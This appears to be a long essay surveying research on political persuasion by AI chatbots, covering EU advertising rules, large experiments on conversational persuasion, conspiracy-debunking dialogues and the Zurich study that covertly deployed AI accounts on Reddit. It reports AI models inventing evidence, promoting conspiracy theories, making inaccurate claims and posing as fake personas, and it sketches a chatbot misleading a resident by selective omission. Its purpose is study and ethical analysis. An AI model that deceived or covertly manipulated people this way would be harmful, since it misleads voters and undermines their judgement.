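The legal scholar Max van Drunen notes that the regulation contains the first definition of political advertising in EU law. The definition covers messages by or for a political actor, and messages designed and likely to influence an election, normally where someone pays for them or a campaign produces them itself. If a European party hired a company like Convos to text voters, the texts would probably be covered, since the software writes them on the party's behalf. A favourable mention by an AI assistant would probably be covered too if a candidate had paid the assistant's developer for it.

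An ordinary answer to a resident who asks about the tram is probably outside the definition. Nobody has paid for it, and if the model favours the tram because of an accident of training, nobody designed it to influence the vote. A chatbot's memory of a user may also slant its answers without any sponsor. The regulation is built around payment, which works well for advertisements because they seldom appear unless somebody pays, but a model's disposition can affect millions of answers without any payment.

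Even where the rules apply, an ad library needs a fixed text, as does the filing of lawyers' letters that the U.S. Supreme Court proposed in *Shapero*. A texting campaign may instead hold a million conversations, each partly written by a voter who may have mentioned her divorce or her debts. Publishing them would expose the voters as well as the sponsor. The sponsor's name, payments and instructions to the model could be public, but only auditors who must protect the voters' privacy should see samples of the conversations. Rivals could then see the campaign's instructions, but not everything the chatbot said.

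The rule on consent is easier to adapt. Unlike the friends of Kogan's quiz-takers, a user usually tells a chatbot about herself directly. But if she mentions her small pension to get help with a budget, she has not agreed to let a campaign use it in an argument about the tram's cost. A developer could follow the European rule by using such details for political persuasion only with her separate consent.

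The experiments on targeted messages apply less well to chatbots, because they tested texts and videos prepared in advance. A chatbot can ask a resident what worries her, and she may tell it that its last argument did not convince her. Rand thought political advertisers lack this kind of feedback. Weak results for microtargeted advertisements therefore offer little reassurance about conversations with chatbots.

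Europe's experience also shows how companies may respond to rules they find too costly. A chatbot developer facing similar duties could make its model refuse every question about elections. That would prevent hidden political targeting by the model, but the wheelchair user would get no answer when she asks whether she will be able to board the tram.

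## Experiments that compare AI conversation with a written message

Researchers can show some people a written message, let others talk to a chatbot that argues for the same position, and compare how far their opinions move. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom and tested 19 language models on 707 political positions.

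Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They had to complete at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Other participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

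A written message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points compared with the control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it 2.94 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. The message therefore had about two thirds of the conversation's effect for both models. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

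These figures do not show that the chance to reply caused the difference, because the people who talked with the model probably also received more argument. A model that answers seven times usually writes much more than 200 words.

### Why an earlier experiment found no gain

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues published in May 2025, reports almost no benefit from conversation. Its two experiments involved 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 either wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the reader, argued its case in a six-turn conversation, or conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing their minds. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. The two messages and the argument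 were about equally persuasive, and the interview was often the least persuasive. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams tested different things. Argyle's team wanted to isolate the effect of engaging with an argument, so they checked that the core arguments were similar in every condition. Their participants could answer back but heard little that was new, and their conversations lasted a few minutes at most. In the *Science* experiments, the models had more time and could keep adding material. The choice of issues may also have mattered, since most Americans have heard the case for and against immigration many times, while few Britons can have heard both sides of all 707 positions.

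If this explanation is right, conversation persuades more because it gives the speaker time to say more, and because a person who has asked a question will read the answer. The ability to reply would add little persuasive power by itself.

### Personal data in a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested three ways of giving a model information about the person it was talking to. The simplest told the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The other two trained models on this information and nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

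This estimate is precise but fairly narrow. The models without personal data still responded to what each participant typed, which is itself a form of personalisation. The experiments therefore show that a profile adds little to a conversation, but not how persuasive a chatbot would be if it ignored what the participant said.

The best-known evidence that profiles do help comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each on a randomly assigned side. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received six facts about the person they faced, including age, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people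 who debated a human without them. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those without them.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 with personal facts also beat GPT-4 without them, but that result rested on a calculation error. According to Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026), the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with enough uncertainty that the true effect could be zero (P = 0.07). The advantage over human opponents stands, but the experiment is no longer evidence that personal data produced it. The researchers also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Tailoring may matter more when a speaker has two sentences than when it has nine minutes, though nobody has tested this directly.

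These results weaken the usual fear about personalisation, which is that a chatbot is dangerous because it knows its user's profile. They do not affect Tsai's moral objection to advice that presumes to judge a particular person, because that objection does not depend on the advice working.

### More claims and more errors

The *Science* experiments assigned each model one of eight strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Imitating deep canvassing, or recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked worse than the bare instruction. Kalla and Broockman had found nearly the opposite in door-to-door canvassing, where stories changed attitudes and arguments alone did not. But they were trying to reduce prejudice against a group, and prejudice may respond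 to different things than policy opinions do.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute their result to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained for public use.

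Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The errors seem to be a by-product of how much the AI says, not what makes it persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AIs persuade equally well whether they are truthful or lying. Developers therefore have no excuse for leaving the falsehoods in, because removing them would apparently make the AI only a little less persuasive.

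The importance of facts is disputed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same information instruction on newer models and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half. In an exploratory analysis of 4,790 conversations, changes of opinion were strongly associated with urging people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative, but had no clear connection with citing sources and numbers. Chen and colleagues recognise that this may only mean that models urge action once someone has started to agree. Their results give good reason to doubt that adding facts helps every model, but they do not overturn the finding that models which say more tend to persuade more.

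### Advertisements and elections

AI wrote the 200-word messages, but a real campaign's main alternative to a chatbot is an advertisement. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues compared the two on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A 30–60 second video of a human advocate raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with AI raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, AI raised support by 13.6 points and the human advocate by 5.9, but the second figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment because the video had failed to load. These figures are changes in the share of people who were supporters, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 0–100 scale. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one with the short message, because it set a short video against a conversation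 that typically ran to seven turns.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbot conversations about political candidates in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may simply make a model argue badly.

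According to Scientific American, the largest shift occurred among 500 people who discussed a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. A vote on a tram line is probably closer to that measure than to a presidential election, because most voters start out knowing less about it.

Lin's team also found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, across countries and models. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that AI persuasion can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when the AI is told to be truthful. Two rival campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instructions to be truthful, and one campaign's chatbot could still make more inaccurate claims to voters than the other's.

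### AI against debaters and canvassers

A fairer test compares AI with skilled people who persuade through the same text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, with 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three experiments concerned British policy questions, and the human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

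| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

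No individual persuader did better than the AI's average. During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

The most informative test limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

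This is good evidence that the AI won by saying more, and that it didn't need special insight into its listeners or unusual eloquence. The test cannot show how much of the loss came from fewer facts and how much from fewer words or slower replies, because all three changed together. In a separate analysis, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants from the three policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

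### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

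*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, on petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue, which was among the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective way to get signatures was a mixture of all the techniques, including stirring emotion, asking for gradually larger commitments and prompting people to imagine regretting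 inaction.

This complicates the defence that chatbots merely inform people. That defence fits changes of opinion fairly well, but the more effective techniques for getting people to act included some that look like the pressure Noggle describes, such as guilt trips. However, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Getting someone to act on a view she already holds seems less intrusive than changing the view, as long as she would not resent the method once she understood it.

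### People who had agreed to talk

The main objection to all these experiments is that the participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Outside a survey, few people will spend nine or fourteen minutes discussing tuition fees with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck" in their *Science* paper, and the low reply rates to campaign chatbots in 2026 suggest they were right.

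The tram campaign can use these results to compare its leaflet with its chatbot. If a fifth of households read the leaflet and each reader moves by the 6.1 points measured for GPT-4o, the average shift across the city is about 1.2 points. If 1% of households talk to the chatbot and each moves by the full nine points, the average is 0.09 points. The chatbot would need to engage more than 13% of households to match the leaflet. Both estimates are too high, because people pay less attention at home than in experiments, but the comparison shows that reach can easily outweigh the advantage of conversation.

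People may also be more suspicious outside the laboratory. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT in short conversations about economic misconceptions and found that it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Supporters of the other side will usually see a campaign's own chatbot as biased.

Researchers can partly answer this objection. Volunteers took part in every condition, so their willingness cannot explain why conversation was more persuasive than the written message, or why AI was more persuasive than the debaters. They could also have left after two exchanges, but most stayed much longer. A small effect remained after five to ten months, so the volunteers were probably not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. This evidence shows that the effects are real for people who are willing to talk,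 but not how many such people there are.

A general-purpose assistant already has its users' attention, but that may not be enough to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot argue covertly with its users for eight weeks, and opinion moved by only about one percentage point.

Participants' consent matters morally as well as statistically. According to Nature Asia, the people in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. They could discount what it told them, and they had agreed to the attempt in advance. A resident who asks her assistant about bus times has had no such warning and has not agreed to be persuaded. The experiments can therefore show that conversation with an AI is persuasive without showing that anyone was wronged.

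### Whether a larger effect is a moral difference

A large persuasive effect is not wrong in itself, because a better argument should persuade more people. For example, a good teacher changes more minds than a dull one, and people don't usually ask her to justify the difference.

The *Science* results also make effect size a poor way to separate conversation from broadcasting. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from the previous August, a larger gain than GPT-4o got from conversing instead of writing a message. If a three-point difference mattered morally, then so would a routine model update. GPT-4.5's written message, at 6.9 points, was also slightly more persuasive than a conversation with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, at about six. Judging persuasion by effect size would therefore count that written message as worse than that conversation.

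Effect size matters when the persuasion is already wrong in some other way. If a third of a chatbot's claims are false, doubling its persuasive power roughly doubles the harm the falsehoods do. The same holds if the chatbot hides its sponsor or is disposed to favour one side. People already treat power this way in other settings. A lorry driver must meet stricter requirements than a cyclist, although driving a lorry is no offence. This supports the view that one-to-one persuasion by AI differs from broadcasting only in degree.

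It also matters who controls persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, expert-level persuasion could help small charities compete with rich rivals. But the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for, and so could favor one side even if both had equal access. Lin's finding about uneven accuracy suggests that models could favor one side without anyone deciding that they should.

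### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

If rational persuasion means giving people reasons they can evaluate, the results look encouraging at first, because the chatbots did best when they gave people information and gained little from knowing their personal details. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), Stafford welcomes the findings as good news. The way the effects faded also offers some support for this reading. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to disappear sooner, but the AI's effect shrank by no larger a proportion than that of the slower human persuaders.

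It is unclear whether participants could evaluate the AI's reasons. In the contest with the debaters, the AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, including the time the other person spent typing. Participants seemed almost unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the speaker had "lied or made things up", and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

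Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot settle. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration that a particular listener cares about, such as whether the tram will stop near her clinic. Either would be a reasonable basis for changing one's mind, at least if the claims were true. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. A speaker who piles up claims for this effect exploits a weakness in their reasoning, even if every claim is accurate.

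An experiment could separate these explanations by padding a conversation with true but irrelevant facts. If opinions moved just as far, the effect would come from the number of facts. Until someone runs it, the cautious conclusion is that presenting many facts is rational persuasion only when the listener has a realistic chance to check the ones that matter. A chatbot could give her that chance by leading with its three strongest arguments, linking each to a source and waiting for her questions. Judging by the slowed-down AI, this might reduce its persuasive effect by about four points, which would leave it about as persuasive as a well-coached debater.

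Even checking all 37 claims would not be enough, because they could all be true and all favour the tram. Argyle's commentary on the December papers, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), observes that the democratic ideal of letting the better argument win works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A one-sided leaflet has the same fault, but it is only 200 words long, and the reader knows that she has heard only one side's case. After a chatbot has spent fifteen minutes answering all her questions, a resident could easily believe that she has heard both sides.

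## AI dialogues about conspiracy theories and respect for autonomy

In a conversation, a person can give her own reasons and get an answer to them, which a leaflet doesn't allow. This is the best argument that conversation respects people more than broadcasting does. Experiments on conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people, are a good test of the argument because participants begin by saying what they believe and why.

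Many psychologists doubted that such answers would do any good. On a popular account, conspiracy theories satisfy needs for control, certainty or a sense of being special, so believers ignore the evidence against them. That account also affects how others treat believers. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted reasoning with a person and seeing him as someone to manage, cure or train. A campaign that assumes evidence cannot change believers' minds will tend to manage them rather than reason with them.

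### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence could change believers' minds if it addressed their own reasons. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it at least 50. About 60% of them then discussed the theory with the model. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to talk them out of the belief. The others talked to it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the sentence again.

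In the figures first published, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. In both, people who had discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and detected no fading of the effect. Political opinions had moved back much faster in the experiments with GPT-4o.

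The team later had to correct the data. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in June 2026, Phelan explains that the paper and the analysis had applied the screening rules differently, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September. The main sample fell from 2,190 people to 2,044, but the average reduction in belief was still about 20% and lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound.

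### The argument in steps

The case that such a dialogue respects autonomy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The chatbot answers the reasons that the listener herself has given.
2. What it tells her is true and does not mislead her.
3. She can check the claims that matter to her.
4. A good reason from her can change the chatbot's position.
5. Influence of this kind works through her own judgement and so respects her autonomy. A message written for everyone cannot answer her reasons or change in response to them, so dialogue respects her autonomy better.

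The conclusion is plausible if all four premises are true. But each premise describes how a particular conversation goes, and any of them can be false of a conversation with a chatbot.

### Answering the listener's reasons

The evidence for the first premise is strong. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 believers, removing possible causes of the effect one at a time.

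| Version of the conversation | Model | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| Instructions to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Introduced to participants as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Advance warning of the persuasive aim | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Persuasion without evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
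| Original dialogue | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no chance to reply | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated topic | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The experiment with GPT-4 could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the other ingredients may still have smaller effects.

The conversations suggest why the facts mattered so much. When instructed not to use evidence, the model still told people that their theory was false, and it was just as friendly as before. It used stories and analogies, and in 91% of its opening messages it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. But it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Beliefs changed more in conversations with more evidence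 and cited sources, but not in those with more rapport or storytelling. People who became less confident in their theory mostly credited the facts and logic. However, the instruction removed reasoning and sources along with facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts.

The shorter replies contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and belief fell at least as far. This suggests that, at least on this subject, believers responded to relevant evidence and not simply to the number of claims. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with low trust moved by 10.7 points, so deference to AI cannot explain most of the effect.

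Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A dialogue that answered a participant's specific claim reduced belief more than simply stating that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values did not significantly increase the effect. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a similar pattern in an analysis of many earlier studies, where arguments had larger effects when they addressed the specific belief being measured. This is encouraging morally as well as practically, because replying to what someone has said presumes less about her than guessing what kind of person she is.

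The single tailored message is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect even though participants could not reply to it. They had still written down their reasons, and the message responded to those reasons. So most of the benefit comes from having one's own reasons answered, which takes only one reply. Further rounds are still morally useful because they let the listener object that the answer missed her point.

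It might also seem disrespectful to ask for someone's reasons only to find out what to attack. A developer can avoid much of this problem by instructing the model to inform people rather than persuade them, which appeared to work just as well.

### The same format used to spread falsehoods

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, show that the second premise can easily be false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In three of the four experiments, they allowed the model to invent evidence.

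A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, reducing belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Yet people who heard the case for a theory rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard the case against it, and they considered the model just as unbiased.

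These participants also stated their reasons and got a personal answer, so the format alone doesn't give truth an advantage in changing the average person's mind. Truth may produce large changes more often, though. Among people who talked with the model without safeguards, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The models promoted conspiracies because the researchers told them to, so the results show what a dishonest operator could do, not how chatbots usually behave.

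In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11 points when it argued against them, but the increase when it argued in favour shrank by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. This was partly because the model did not argue for the conspiracy in 15% of the conversations where it was meant to, and often argued against it instead as it set out accurate facts.

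When the model did argue for the conspiracy, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, even though the share of false claims had fallen from 22.8% to 5.9%. It could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, so the premise has to require more than true sentences. In the original *Science* study, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims true and one misleading, but checking claims one by one would not catch a misleading selection.

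Newer models differed greatly when they were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a persuasive chatbot is truthful therefore depends heavily on how its developer built it.

An honest chatbot must also be able to tell someone that her suspicion is correct. A few participants in the original study named real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments on mind control. The model did not reduce belief in those, although there were too few cases to prove much. A later paper, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), examines theories about events still developing. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*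 (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched. Truthfulness is harder to guarantee while events are developing, because in the days after an assassination attempt nobody knows all the facts, and some early suspicions will turn out to be right.

### Whether the listener can check

The participants could reject the model's claims, but checking them was difficult. In the experiments with GPT-4o, the model typically produced 12 or 13 specific, checkable claims in under six minutes, and Costello and colleagues write that "people cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". The consent form had warned that some information might be inaccurate, but people evidently believed it anyway.

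One participant was 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

Corrections also worked on average. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, they reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. This is good evidence that a false belief learned from a chatbot can be corrected. But the correction came within minutes, after a written notice that the AI might have used false information, and from a model that had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions. A person who talks to a chatbot at home normally gets none of this help. The chemtrails participant may also have believed whichever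 model spoke last, in which case the correction did little for that person's own judgement.

In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than nine points with any model, and the increases could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about posting something that may be false, partly because it could hurt their reputation. If so, a private conversation can change what someone believes without the caution she would feel in public. And if she never repeats the belief, nobody can correct it, whereas critics can correct a newspaper article for all its readers.

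### Whether the chatbot can change its position

The last premise, reciprocity, is the weakest. Strawson thought that someone who sees another person only as a thing to manage can at most pretend to reason with him. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the conclusion in advance. The participant's reasons affected which arguments she heard, but were not supposed to change the conclusion the model argued for. When the model given the truth instruction abandoned its assigned side, it apparently did so because of the facts, not because the participant had persuaded it.

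People seem to notice that the exchange is unequal and, surprisingly, respond by arguing less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments with his colleague Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants they were talking to a person and others they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI expressed less disagreement, used words like "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

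Participants in the pilot studies said they saw little point in arguing with an AI because it has no real opinions or its position is fixed. People argued more when the researchers told them the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it, and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they could not answer. So a chance to reply offers little protection to people who think replying is pointless.

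Arguing less may not be bad. Tomaino points out that people who argue come up with reasons for what they already believe, which makes them harder to persuade. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which people were more open to an opposing political message if they thought an AI had written it. The participants saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person would be.

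That openness is reasonable only if those beliefs are true. In Tomaino's experiments, the model was trying to persuade people, and would have argued the other side if they had started with the opposite view. Someone who stops defending her view because the speaker cannot be persuaded is making a mistake, since a speaker with a fixed conclusion deserves more scrutiny.

This effect probably explains little of the drop in conspiracy beliefs. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which people changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert. Introducing the conversation as a debate did not make it less persuasive either. Evidence may matter more on a question of fact than on the best time to exercise, which is largely a matter of taste.

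Language models sometimes yield to persuasion and sometimes resist it. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) reports that they change their agreement with claims under persuasion, including claims that are misinformation, and that the shift grows over several rounds. MIT Sloan describes the opposite behaviour in a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's answer to a business case, it defended the answer harder the more they pushed. Reciprocity would mean giving way to a good objection and holding out against a bad one, however often the user repeats it. A chatbot that gives in to persistence, or resists more because of it, is responding to pressure instead.

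Defenders of chatbots can fairly reply that an encyclopedia's text does not change in response to its reader either, and nobody feels wronged by it. A teacher is also unlikely to stop believing that the earth is round because of anything a pupil tells her. But an encyclopedia's reader is not asked for her reasons, and the teacher's view depends on evidence that could have turned out differently. It would be too much to require that any particular user be likely to change a chatbot's position. It is more reasonable to require that a chatbot that asks for a user's reasons either be open to changing its conclusion for some possible reason or at least tell her that it is not.

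### One suspicion, two conversations

Suppose a resident tells a chatbot she is 70% sure that the city has hidden the tram's true cost to help a contractor, because the city blacked out eleven pages of the cost report and a councillor had lunch with the contractor a week before the report came out. The conversation could go two ways. In both, the chatbot replies three times, politely and at the same length, and every sentence it writes is true.

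In one version, the chatbot first explains that the missing pages contain rival firms' bids, which the city must keep secret until it signs a contract. It links to the rule and to the date when the pages will become public. She accepts this but asks about the lunch. The chatbot says it does not know what the two discussed, but that councillors have to record such meetings in a public register. She looks and finds the lunch listed with no purpose given. The chatbot agrees that it is fair to ask the councillor what the lunch was for, and concludes only that the missing pages are not evidence of a cover-up.

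In the other version, the AI thanks her for raising two important points. It tells her that auditors have examined the transport department nine times without finding fraud but leaves out that none of the audits covered the tram. When she asks about the lunch, it says that big projects make many people uneasy and adds six facts about how the city awards contracts. When she asks again, it praises her open mind and returns to the audits.

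She ends both conversations 40% sure, so they would look equally successful in an experiment that recorded only her ratings. But if she had been right and the councillor had taken a bribe, the first conversation would have left her with a date, a register and a question that might expose it. The second would have been the same whether or not he had taken a bribe, and would have reassured her just as much. Even a leaflet that explained the bidding rule and gave the publication date would have been more respectful than the second conversation, although it could not have answered her question about the lunch.

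## The hidden AI accounts on Reddit and the effect of disclosure

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Unlike a resident who asks a chatbot about the tram, these members did not know they were talking to a machine. On the forum, a user posts an opinion and invites others to change it, and every direct reply has to challenge that opinion. If a reply persuades the poster, he awards it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change.

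*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For the first, AI models saw only the post. For the second, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software drafted 16 replies to each post and picked the best in a knockout tournament. It posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, once a researcher had read it.

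Posters gave deltas to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model, compared with 3% of human comments. The profiles again seem to have added almost nothing. These figures are rough because the researchers dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts after users deleted them. A delta also records a polite concession rather than a lasting change of mind.

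### Invented lives

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the people the accounts had claimed to be. They included a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a man who said that a 22-year-old woman had targeted him for sex when he was 15.

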